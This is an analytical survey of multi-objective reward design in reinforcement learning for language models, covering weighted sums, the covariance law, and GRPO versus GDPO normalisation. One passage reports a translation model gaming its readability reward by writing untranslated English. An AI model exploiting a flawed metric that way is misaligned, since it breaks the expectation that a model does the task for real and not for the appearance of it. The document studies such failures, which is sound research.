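Transforming the final scores of a short answer is simple, but most control tasks give rewards one step at a time. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied which goals can be expressed by a Markov reward function, the ordinary kind that depends only on the current step. In their setting, every policy has an expected return under each reward component, and a multi-objective goal is any rule that ranks policies by these returns.

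Skalse and Abate proved that if any ordinary reward function reproduces the desired ranking of policies, then some weighted sum of the components does too. So if no weights work, no other ordinary reward function will either. They describe this result as a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem. They also checked rules based on the lowest return, strict priorities, thresholds and constraints, and found that no ordinary reward function can express them except in trivial cases, such as when the same component is the lowest for every policy.

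Skalse and Abate proved that if two ordinary reward functions put every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. No ordinary reward function can therefore turn every return into its square root, which is a common way to express caution. For example, many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5, and no general re-scoring of the individual steps can make the total reflect that preference.

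Balance and caution depend on the past. If an agent can collect a point of either metric at each step, it keeps them balanced by choosing whichever it has less of. But an ordinary reward function always has a best policy that depends only on the current state, so it can never require the agent to remember the points it collected earlier.

Both results have limits. The first applies only when the reward function must rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward function can make any one chosen policy the best, as long as that policy always takes the same action in the same state. The designer could reward those actions, but would have to know the right policy in advance.

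The result about individual runs covers every conceivable trajectory, but a particular task may allow far fewer. When different histories never lead to the same state, each state identifies the history that led to it, and the designer can transform the return freely. The earlier driving example had only three trajectories, so changing the crash reward to −9,990 could change the acceptable risk without changing how the trajectories were ranked.

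Text generation has the same structure, because the state is the prompt and everything written so far, and different texts never lead to the same state. A designer can score a finished answer on completeness and brevity and use the lower score as the reward for the final token. A fixed weighted sum is therefore convenient but not necessary for single answers. The first result still applies to goals about averages over many answers, such as a cap on the share of questions the assistant refuses.

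### Is a single number enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They say a scalar reward, which is a single number, can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as risk-averse utilities. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will also solve the special cases.

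Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a list of rewards is the general case, since a single reward is a list of length one. Collapsing a longer list into one number loses information. They point out that no weights favour a policy in a dent in the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent strict priorities.

Their strongest argument for learning about each component of the reward separately is that the designer's priorities may change. Suppose a car has learned from one carefully designed reward that covers travel time, comfort, safety and fuel, and then the price of fuel rises sharply. The designer has to rewrite the reward and train the car again. A car that had learned about each component separately could switch to a more economical policy at once.

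*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes the best case for a single number. It shows that a scalar reward can always express someone's preferences over histories if those preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory. The reward at each step is the change in the utility of the history so far, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. For example, suppose utility is the lower of a completeness score and a brevity score, and both start at 0. Raising completeness to 4 gives a reward of 0, and then raising brevity to 4 gives a reward of 4. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom about how they change when an event is added to the start of the histories.

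Silver and colleagues let the environment's response depend on the whole history, so their reward does not have to be ordinary in Skalse and Abate's sense. The argument from dents therefore counts against fixed weights on separate metrics, but not against using a single number. A single number fails only when preferences break an axiom, as strict priorities do. Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on an average return can violate both independence and continuity. Mathematics cannot settle whether to give up the axioms or the preferences, because that depends on what people want.

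The argument about changes of mind does not depend on the axioms. As in the case of the robot that smashed the vase, a single total does not show how much each component contributed, which is a good reason to keep the components separate even when training uses only their total.

The two groups also partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. They suggest it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation, and conclude that intelligence may emerge from almost any reward. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a short version of their reply, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) regard unrestricted pursuit of such a goal as inherently dangerous. Even if the pebble collector became as capable as Silver and colleagues expect, its behaviour could still be unwanted.

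### What a non-linear rule costs

One practical problem with abandoning the weighted sum is that the agent may need to remember the rewards it has already collected. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example in which utility is the lower of two reward totals. The first step gives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses between the same two rewards. If it remembers what it received, it can choose the other one and always finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. If it sees only the current state, it chooses wrongly half the time and finishes with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so its average utility is 2.

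The usual remedy is an augmented state, which combines the agent's current situation with the sum of its rewards so far. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues found that when rewards are discounted, the augmented state must also include the time step, because a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The best action can differ for each combination of situation, past rewards and time, so the agent has more to learn.

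Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent relying on an augmented state still needs its rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, because it must keep a running total of them. Earlier work had overlooked this requirement, which does not apply to an agent with an ordinary reward. Meeting it is easy in a video game, where the program that calculates the score is always present. It is harder for a robot that learned to fold clothes or handle fluids in a laboratory, because the reward may have come from motion-capture equipment, thermal cameras and other sensors that the robot's eventual owner will not have.

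A learned reward model could estimate the missing rewards, but adding one after training can fail. In the two-step example, the model would learn that the first step gives a reward of (2, 2) on average. The agent cannot tell from this estimate which reward it actually received, so its average utility falls back to 2. Vamplew and Foale also add a safe route that always gives (3, 3). An agent should ignore this route if it can see its rewards, for a utility of 4, and otherwise take it for a utility of 3. They therefore recommend training with the estimated rewards whenever the real ones will be unavailable later.

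The memory problem does not arise in some tasks. Vamplew and Foale note that an agent does not need an augmented state if all its rewards arrive at the end of a run, as when an assistant receives its scores for a finished answer.

Another problem affects value-based learners, which estimate the future reward of each action and choose the action with the best estimate. With several reward components, the estimate is a list of averages, and averaging can make a good action look worse than it is. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues call this value function interference. In their example, utility is twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One action leads to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. Their average is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. The other action always gives (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. The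 learner therefore prefers the second action and loses 2 points of utility each time.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested this with 100 training runs at each of many settings. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one of the runs ended with the worse action. Only very high rates succeeded, and the researchers doubt that such rates would work on more complex tasks.

Interference can occur even in a deterministic environment. If two later actions have equal utility and the learner picks between them at random, the estimates for earlier steps blend their different outcomes in the same way. In a second experiment, a fixed rule for breaking ties reduced the share of runs that ended with the wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points but did not eliminate the problem. A weighted sum avoids this problem because averaging two outcomes with the same weighted total gives that same total.

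Non-linear rules are also more sensitive to errors in the estimates. When Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues added the same amount to every estimate in the submarine task, choosing by weighted sum led to no additional mistakes. With a rule that maximised treasure subject to a time limit, small errors caused many wrong choices, and larger ones made almost every choice wrong.

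## Why does training improve some metrics and damage others?

The weights determine which policy earns the most reward, but not the path training takes towards it. Along the way, a component can get worse even though improving it would raise the combined reward. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) use the term cross-objective interference for cases where training on a combined reward improves some components while others degrade. They derived a short formula that predicts when this will happen, then trained language models with nine scalarization algorithms to see how often it does.

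### The covariance law

Take one prompt and all the answers a model might give to it. Answer y has probability p(y) and combined score s(y). An idealised training step finds the probabilities that give the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the current ones. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηs(y)), where η is the step size, and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities still add up to 1:

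p⁺(y) = p(y) exp(ηs(y)) / Z.

When η is small, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs. Z is the average of these factors, so it is close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the model's average score. Dividing gives

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y)[1 + η(s(y) − s̄)].

This is the usual update in favour of answers that beat a baseline. Now consider a single component r, such as correctness. Its average changes by η times the average of r(y)(s(y) − s̄), and that average is the covariance of r and s:

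change in average r ≈ η Cov(r, s), where Cov(r, s) = average of rs − (average of r)(average of s).

The error is of order η², so for a small enough step the covariance's sign determines whether the component rises or falls. It rises if answers with high combined scores also tend to do well on that component, and falls if they tend to do badly. Averaging over prompts extends the law to a whole training set. Lu and Jiang show that it also holds under clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability in GRPO and similar methods, as long as clipping removes only a small part of the update.

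If s is a weighted sum, its covariance with a component r has one term per component: Cov(r, s) = w₁Cov(r, r₁) + … + wₙCov(r, rₙ). The term for r itself is its weight times its variance, which is never negative. The other terms can be negative, and a large weight on another component can make the total covariance negative.

Suppose an assistant's answers to a question score either 1 or 0 on correctness and on brevity, so there are four kinds of answer. The designer has given brevity a weight of 2 and correctness a weight of 1.

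| Answer | Share now | Combined score | Share after one step (η = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong | 40% | 2 | 41.9% |
| Long and right | 40% | 1 | 37.9% |
| Short and right | 10% | 3 | 11.6% |
| Long and wrong | 10% | 0 | 8.6% |

Half the answers are correct and half are short, but only 10% are both, compared with the 25% expected if the two were unrelated. The covariance of correctness and brevity is therefore 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. The variance of correctness is 0.25, so its covariance with the combined score is 1 × 0.25 + 2 × (−0.15) = −0.05. Correctness therefore falls even though it has a positive weight in the reward. With a step size of 0.1, the law predicts a fall of half a percentage point, and the exact calculation in the table gives almost the same result, a fall from 50% to 49.5%. This happens because the share of long correct answers falls by 2.1 points, while the share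 of short correct answers rises by only 1.6.

At equal weights the covariance is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, and correctness rises. The covariance turns negative, and correctness falls, when brevity's weight exceeds five thirds of correctness's weight. A designer could not calculate this threshold from the reward alone, because it depends on which answers the model currently gives. For a model whose short answers were mostly right, correctness would rise at any positive weights.

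Biologists have long used the same formula for natural selection. In *The Price equation program* (2018), the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, provided individuals pass the trait on unchanged. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the mathematics to learning algorithms. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework with a similar purpose, measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common.

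### What the law leaves open

The covariance law alone can't predict how metrics will change over several updates, because each update changes the mix of answers and hence the covariance. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes the same limit in biology, where the fully abstract equation cannot by itself predict evolution over several rounds of selection.

Repeating the step in the worked example lowers correctness to about 48% after five steps, but correctness is back at 50% after ten and reaches 84% after thirty. Short right answers have the highest combined score, so they eventually replace the others. The early fall is therefore a poor guide to the result of longer training.

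The outcome depends heavily on how common the best answers are at the start. If short right answers and long wrong answers each made up only 0.5% of the total, with the rest split equally between short wrong and long right answers, correctness would fall to 17% after 23 steps and take 46 to recover. A designer who stopped at step 23 would conclude that the reward had ruined the model. If the model never gave a short right answer, correctness would not recover, because the update can only multiply probabilities that are already above zero. Lu and Jiang analyse this case with two answers. If half a model's answers are short and wrong and half are long and right, the weights of 2 and 1 make about 95% of them wrong after 30 steps.

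Rare answers fare worse in real training than in this arithmetic, because training uses a limited number of sampled answers per prompt. If the model gives an answer only once in two hundred attempts, the sample may not include it, and then training cannot reinforce it.

### Nine algorithms on the same task

Lu and Jiang ran their main experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and held out a fifth of them for testing. Each answer received separate scores of 1 or 0 for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. An answer scored 1 for accuracy if its final result matched the reference, and 1 for clarity if it had a marked final result and visible steps, such as numbered items or words like "first" and "then". It scored 1 for conciseness if it was shorter than the average of all the answers the model had produced in training so far, so the threshold fell as the answers got shorter.

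Five of the nine algorithms combine the rewards. They include Linear, which adds the rewards with equal weights; Dynamic, which adjusts the weights during training; and a Lagrangian method, which maximises accuracy and puts more weight on the other two components while they are below set targets. The other four combine gradients, the directions in which each component would push the model's parameters. MGDA, for example, searches for a direction that improves every component. Lu and Jiang also tested their own method, COVER, and ran all ten on three small models. They counted interference when a component fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise, while another component improved.

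By that definition, interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the component that fell. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, which have 1.5 billion parameters. On the instruction-tuned one, accuracy under nearly every method peaked between 0.53 and 0.58, then fell to between 0.38 and 0.46, below its starting value of 0.48. Answers shrank from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340. On Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of about the same size, eight of the ten methods improved all three components. Only Linear caused interference, with accuracy falling 0.20 from its peak. Most designers would try Linear first, so this one failure matters more than the count suggests. But when Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, Linear caused no interference on Qwen3, while the Qwen2.5 models did as badly as before.

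Accuracy also fell in four larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It dropped from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, and ended well below its starting value on Llama 3.1 (0.50 to 0.38) and Ministral (0.74 to 0.51). On DeepSeek-7B, it fell from an already low 0.23 to 0.19. Answers from all four models shortened to about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B again improved on every metric, and its accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another. Its answers shortened too, from about 1,900 tokens to 650, but were still long enough for several steps of working.

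Other tasks had the same pattern. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a summarization task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary dropped from 0.241 to 0.054. The experiments provide almost no evidence about safety, because the one safety component, a toxicity score, was already 0.999 before training.

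Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each component alone.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Accuracy lost from peak | Final clarity | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

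Accuracy fell much less when it was the only reward, so most of the fall came from training on all three rewards together. The table also shows that the clarity reward added little, since training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.893.

It is less clear that anything went wrong in the learning. With equal weights, the jointly trained model's final scores add up to 2.32 out of 3, compared with 2.03 for the model trained only on accuracy. The comparison is rough, because each run measured conciseness against its own earlier answers. Even so, the jointly trained model appears to earn a higher combined reward despite its lower accuracy. Lu and Jiang's definition of interference does not separate failures of learning from trade-offs that increase the weighted reward, and at least some of the interference they report probably comes from such trade-offs.

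### How well covariance predicts the declines

Some of the evidence fits the law well. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then levelled off. Accuracy's covariance with the combined score averaged 0.057 during those steps and 0.009 afterwards. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the helpfulness component fell by 0.04 overall while instruction-following rose by 0.19. Helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of the training prompts, far more than any other component. Lu and Jiang defined helpfulness as a word count capped at 150, so it inevitably conflicted with a reward for brevity.

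Negative covariance does not explain the declines well. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 under Linear, although accuracy's covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. The pass rate on MBPP and coverage on XSum also declined, even though their average covariance was positive.

Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the law being local, meaning that it describes only one update, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If the covariance is positive and the law holds at every step, then accuracy rises at every step and cannot fall overall. Something in real training must differ from the idealised step. The steps may be too large for the approximation. Another possible cause is that an update made for one problem also changes the answers to others, because all the answers depend on the same parameters. Or accuracy may have fallen only on the test problems and not on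 the training problems. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

A common rival explanation is that the metrics' gradients conflict. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) attributes the damage to adding these gradients together, so that an update towards user preferences undoes some of the model's accuracy. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the gradients on three models and found hardly any conflict. The gradients mostly pointed in slightly similar directions early on, then drifted towards being unrelated. Both of these local measures would therefore have led a designer to expect accuracy to rise in runs where it fell. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes a different measure, an "objective conflict coefficient" based on the χ² statistic, and reports that methods built around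 it learn from fewer samples in language, robotics and human-feedback tasks. Nobody seems to have checked whether this coefficient would have flagged the declines on MATH-500.

### Raising a weight when its covariance is low

COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting) uses the law to adjust the component weights during training. After each update, it calculates the covariance between each component's reward and the advantage that each sampled answer received. It keeps a running average of this covariance for each component and compares it with a target. If the average is below the target, COVER multiplies the component's weight by exp(0.05 × shortfall), so a shortfall of 0.3 raises the weight by about 1.5% per step. It never lowers a weight. When every component meets its target, training uses an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards.

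On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, COVER reached a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for Linear, and its accuracy dropped 0.101 from its peak, compared with 0.149 for Linear, averaged over three runs. Lu and Jiang got these results with the highest covariance target for accuracy that they tried, 0.40. The covariance never reached that target, so the controller raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. Answers grew from 116 tokens to 189, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. At a target of 0.15, within the covariance's usual range, COVER did no better than Linear, with a final accuracy of 0.351 and a drop of 0.165 from the peak.

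The improvement thus came from steadily shifting weight to accuracy, and a fixed weight might have done as well. Lu and Jiang tested that idea only on IFEval, where COVER scored 0.714 for instruction-following, compared with 0.676 for weights fixed at COVER's averages and 0.693 for equal weights. These differences are within the noise, since the equal-weight score had a standard deviation of 0.039, so they are only weak evidence that the timing of the weight changes matters.

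COVER also needs time to act. It slowed the gradual decline on MBPP, reducing the loss from 0.141 to 0.090, but again made the output longer. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while COVER raised coverage's share of the total weight only from 33% to 35%. Coverage ended at 0.053 with COVER and 0.054 without it. At 7 billion parameters, only a target of 0.10 reliably helped. A target of 0.40, the best setting for the small model, made the loss from the peak larger than under Linear. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one component by harming another and cannot reverse a collapse.

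### Why some models escape

Neither the covariance law nor COVER explains why Qwen3 models improved on all three components when Qwen2.5 models did not. For this, Lu and Jiang turn to the overall shape of the training problem. They ask when the combined reward satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for some positive constant μ requires

½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V),

where V is the policy's expected score, V* the best possible and ∇V the gradient. Training slows down when the gradient is small, and under this condition the gradient can be small only if the score is already close to the best. Without it, training can stall at a policy that does well on the easy components and poorly on the hard one.

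In their formula, μ is larger if the model already gives the best answer often, if that answer has a high combined score, and if the gradients from its individual tokens reinforce one another. These quantities vary between models, so a reward that works for one model could stall the training of another. Even a favourable μ would guarantee progress only in the combined score, which can rise while one of its component metrics falls.

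As a proof, this does not go through. The formula is

μ = (1/2B)[p*/(1 − p*) × s*γ − 2Bσ],

where p* is the probability of the best answer, s* its score, B the largest possible score, σ the model's maximum sensitivity to its parameters, and γ a constant that is at most about √L × εσ for an answer of L tokens. One of the assumptions caps every token's probability at 1 − ε. An answer of L tokens then has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴸ, which keeps p*/(1 − p*) below 1/(Lε). The positive term is therefore at most about Bσ/√L, which is always smaller than the 2Bσ subtracted from it. So μ is negative for every model that meets the assumptions, and the inequality is trivially true.

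The explanation may still be broadly right, but it is untested. Lu and Jiang say that calculating the token-level quantities takes too much computation for modern language models, and a training method they based on an approximation did not produce the gains they hoped for.

A simpler possibility is that Qwen3 models give more short, correct answers before training starts. In the worked example, how far correctness fell depended on how often the model already gave such answers. Anyone with the models could check this by sampling answers to the training problems and counting the short, correct ones.

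## Do the weights mean what the designer intended?

Lu and Jiang gave all three components equal weights in their basic experiment, but equal weights do not guarantee equal influence on training. Similarly, a metric with a weight of 2 does not necessarily have twice the influence of one with a weight of 1. Influence also depends on each score's units, how much the score varies among the sampled answers, and how easily the model can raise it.

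### Scale and spread

Suppose an assistant's answers score 0 or 1 for correctness and from 0 to 1 for brevity. The designer cares more about brevity, so they give it a weight of 2 and correctness a weight of 1. On one question, half the sampled answers are correct, so correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5. The answers are all about the same length, and brevity has a standard deviation of only 0.05, which weighting doubles to 0.1. The total scores still differ mainly in correctness, so the update mainly rewards correctness, despite brevity's larger weight.

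Units matter for the same reason. A penalty of 1 per hundred tokens has ten times the spread of a penalty of 1 per thousand tokens, so switching between them has the same effect as changing the weight tenfold.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward component correlates with the advantage. If the components are uncorrelated, each one's correlation is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. In their example, two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, so the total's is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Doubling the weight on the first reward raises its correlation only to 0.37, while the second's is still 0.93. The first reward would need a weight of 5 to have equal influence.

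They also trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, scoring accuracy and readability separately. In the run for which they plotted the spread of each score, readability varied more than accuracy throughout. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write simple English instead of Japanese, which raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. When the target language was Chinese, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

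The readability score was also a bad metric because it favoured untranslated English, and its large spread gave the model a strong incentive to produce it. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese, the share of such output fell to 1.2% with the same training method.

### What GRPO does with a sum

When GRPO has several rewards to work with, the usual practice is to add them up for each answer j, giving a total sⱼ = w₁r₁ⱼ + … + wₙrₙⱼ, and then calculate the advantage as

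Aⱼ = (sⱼ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group of answers to one question. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, argue that this throws information away. Their simplest case has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards with equal weights, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap is twice as large, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are the same.

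| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues think an answer that earns both rewards should produce a stronger signal than an answer that earns one, when the alternative earns neither. That seems reasonable, but a group of two exaggerates the problem. In a group of sixteen, answers with totals of 0, 1 and 2 can appear together, and GRPO then gives them three different advantages. It still loses the absolute size of the gaps on each question and any difference between answers with the same total.

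*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, gives a general proof of the point about equal totals. Whether treating equal totals alike is a fault depends on what the weights mean. If a designer weights correctness and brevity equally and intends the weights as an exchange rate, they have already decided that a long right answer is as good as a short wrong one. In that case, GRPO discards only information that the designer chose to treat as irrelevant.

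### Normalising each reward first

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It calculates a separate advantage for each reward k,

Aₖⱼ = (rₖⱼ − mean of rₖ) / (standard deviation of rₖ),

and only then applies the weights and adds: Aⱼ = w₁A₁ⱼ + … + wₙAₙⱼ. A last step rescales the results across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without that step. Ichihara and colleagues had published the separate normalisation a few months earlier, with equal weights and no batch step.

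With two answers, a reward contributes nothing if the answers tie on it. Otherwise it contributes −0.71 to the lower-scoring answer and 0.71 to the higher-scoring one. Answers with totals of 0 and 2 differ on both rewards, so their contributions add up to −1.41 and 1.41.

Liu and colleagues also count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more as the number of answers or rewards grows. This is weak evidence, since adding random noise would also produce more distinct values. One of their examples is wrong. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the second reward is the exact reverse of the first, so at equal weights the two normalised scores cancel and GDPO gives no signal either.

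### Results on tool calling

The better evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, using 4,000 examples and four sampled answers per question. A format reward was 1 if the output had all required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward, from −3 to 3, measured how closely the tool names, parameter names and values matched a reference. The table gives averages over five runs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

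| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO also did better on the 3-billion-parameter model, but by less: 40.9% against 39.2% for accuracy and 82.2% against 81.6% for format.

The correctness scale is six times as wide as the format scale, so GRPO implicitly gave correctness more weight. GDPO removed that extra weight, which may account for some of its advantage. Running GRPO with the correctness score divided by six would show how much.

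The 0% result is surprising because dropping the division restores the difference between a group of answers with totals of 0 and 1 and a group with totals of 0 and 2. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 also dropped it, for other reasons. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, but the score ranges suggest a more specific explanation. When four answers are equally correct and differ only in format, GRPO's division scales that difference up to a full-sized advantage. Without the division, a format difference is never larger than 1, while differences in correctness can reach 6, so format has little influence on the update. If this explanation is right, the model had been able to learn the format only because GRPO divided by the spread.

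### When changing the weight changes little

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a designer could control priorities by adjusting a weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length. These are the results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

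| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit, and the number was slightly lower at 0.5 than at 0.75. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it, and even then fewer than 5% of answers were too long, compared with 85.6% before training. GRPO's accuracy rose steadily as the length weight fell, but the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

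Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models traded accuracy for shorter answers as the weights specified. Before training, accuracy on AIME was 55.4%. GRPO at equal weights lowered it by 5.2 percentage points and lowered the share of over-long answers by 83.5 points. At that rate, shortening the answers raises the combined reward whenever the length weight is above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06, and all four length weights were well above that. The estimate is rough, because the models trained on other problems and shortening the last few answers probably reduced accuracy the most. Still, a weight of 0.25 makes bringing four answers within the limit worth as much as one right answer, which is too high if the designer meant that length hardly matters.

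A reward's influence also depends on how much it varies across the sampled answers to a question. Once every answer is within the length limit, the length reward is the same for all of them and contributes nothing to the advantages, whatever its weight. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give the length reward only for correct answers, which changes the reward itself instead of the weight.

### The weights that normalisation adds

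GDPO corrects for accidental differences in scale, but it does this by dividing each weight by the spread of its metric. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) derive how much the advantage changes when one reward changes slightly. The leading factor is wₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is the reward's standard deviation within the group. The designer sets wₖ, but σₖ depends on the answers the model happens to give to each question.

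Suppose the model gives sixteen answers to a question, eight right and eight wrong. All are within the length limit except one of the right answers. Being right and being within the limit each earn a reward of 1, and the two rewards have equal weights.

| Answer | Number | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage (before the batch step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 7 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
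| Short and wrong | 8 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Long and right | 1 | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO treats the long right answer and the short wrong ones as equally bad, as the equal weights imply. GDPO penalizes the long right answer almost four times as heavily as the short wrong ones, because few answers in this group break the length limit and the length metric therefore has a small spread. Doubling the weight on correctness would give the long right answer a total of 2 and the short wrong ones 1, but GDPO would still rank the long right answer slightly lower, at −1.81 against −1.69. If half the answers had been too long, the two metrics would have counted equally under equal weights.

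GRPO keeps the exchange rate between the raw scores the same on every question but lets the metric with the widest range dominate. GDPO makes each metric's influence proportional to its weight when the answers differ on that metric, but lets the exchange rate vary from question to question. The exchange rate also varies over time, because the spreads of the scores change as the model learns. *SAW* (2026), which trained a model on the same tool-calling task with plain GRPO, reports that correctness levelled off early while the format score was still changing.

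Magnifying a metric with little spread can be useful. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to care for people with dementia, lists as a benefit of GDPO that a safety score with little variation still gets large advantages. If one answer in sixteen is dangerous, a designer probably wants a strong push against it. But GDPO can't distinguish a rare danger from measurement error. If a learned politeness score puts all sixteen answers between 0.80 and 0.82, the differences may be meaningless, yet GDPO makes them as large as the difference between right and wrong answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for GRPO with a single reward and a given amount of noise, the minimum error in the update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples that minimum. Because GDPO divides each reward by its own standard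 deviation, one nearly constant metric can add noise even when the total reward varies widely.

### Tests by other researchers

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics with a correctness reward and a length reward. GDPO left both models they tested less accurate than before training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 25.8% accuracy over five benchmarks before training, 13.4% after GDPO and 39.0% after GRPO on summed rewards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 33.3%, 14.7% and 46.3%. Nearly all answers from both GDPO-trained models were within the length limit.

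This looks like the fault in the sixteen-answer example, since long answers were rare before training, when over 90% of answers were within the limit. But separate normalisation can't be the whole cause, because Jiang and colleagues also tested a version without GDPO's final batch step, which reached 38.8% and 45.4%, almost as good as summing. The batch step multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, so it changes the size of the updates but not which answers they reinforce. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* calculates that factor for a single reward. If the answers differ in reward on only M of the B questions in a batch, the factor is √(B/M), so the remaining signals double when the answers to three quarters of the questions tie. Larger updates, or settings that suited the other methods better, could explain the collapse.

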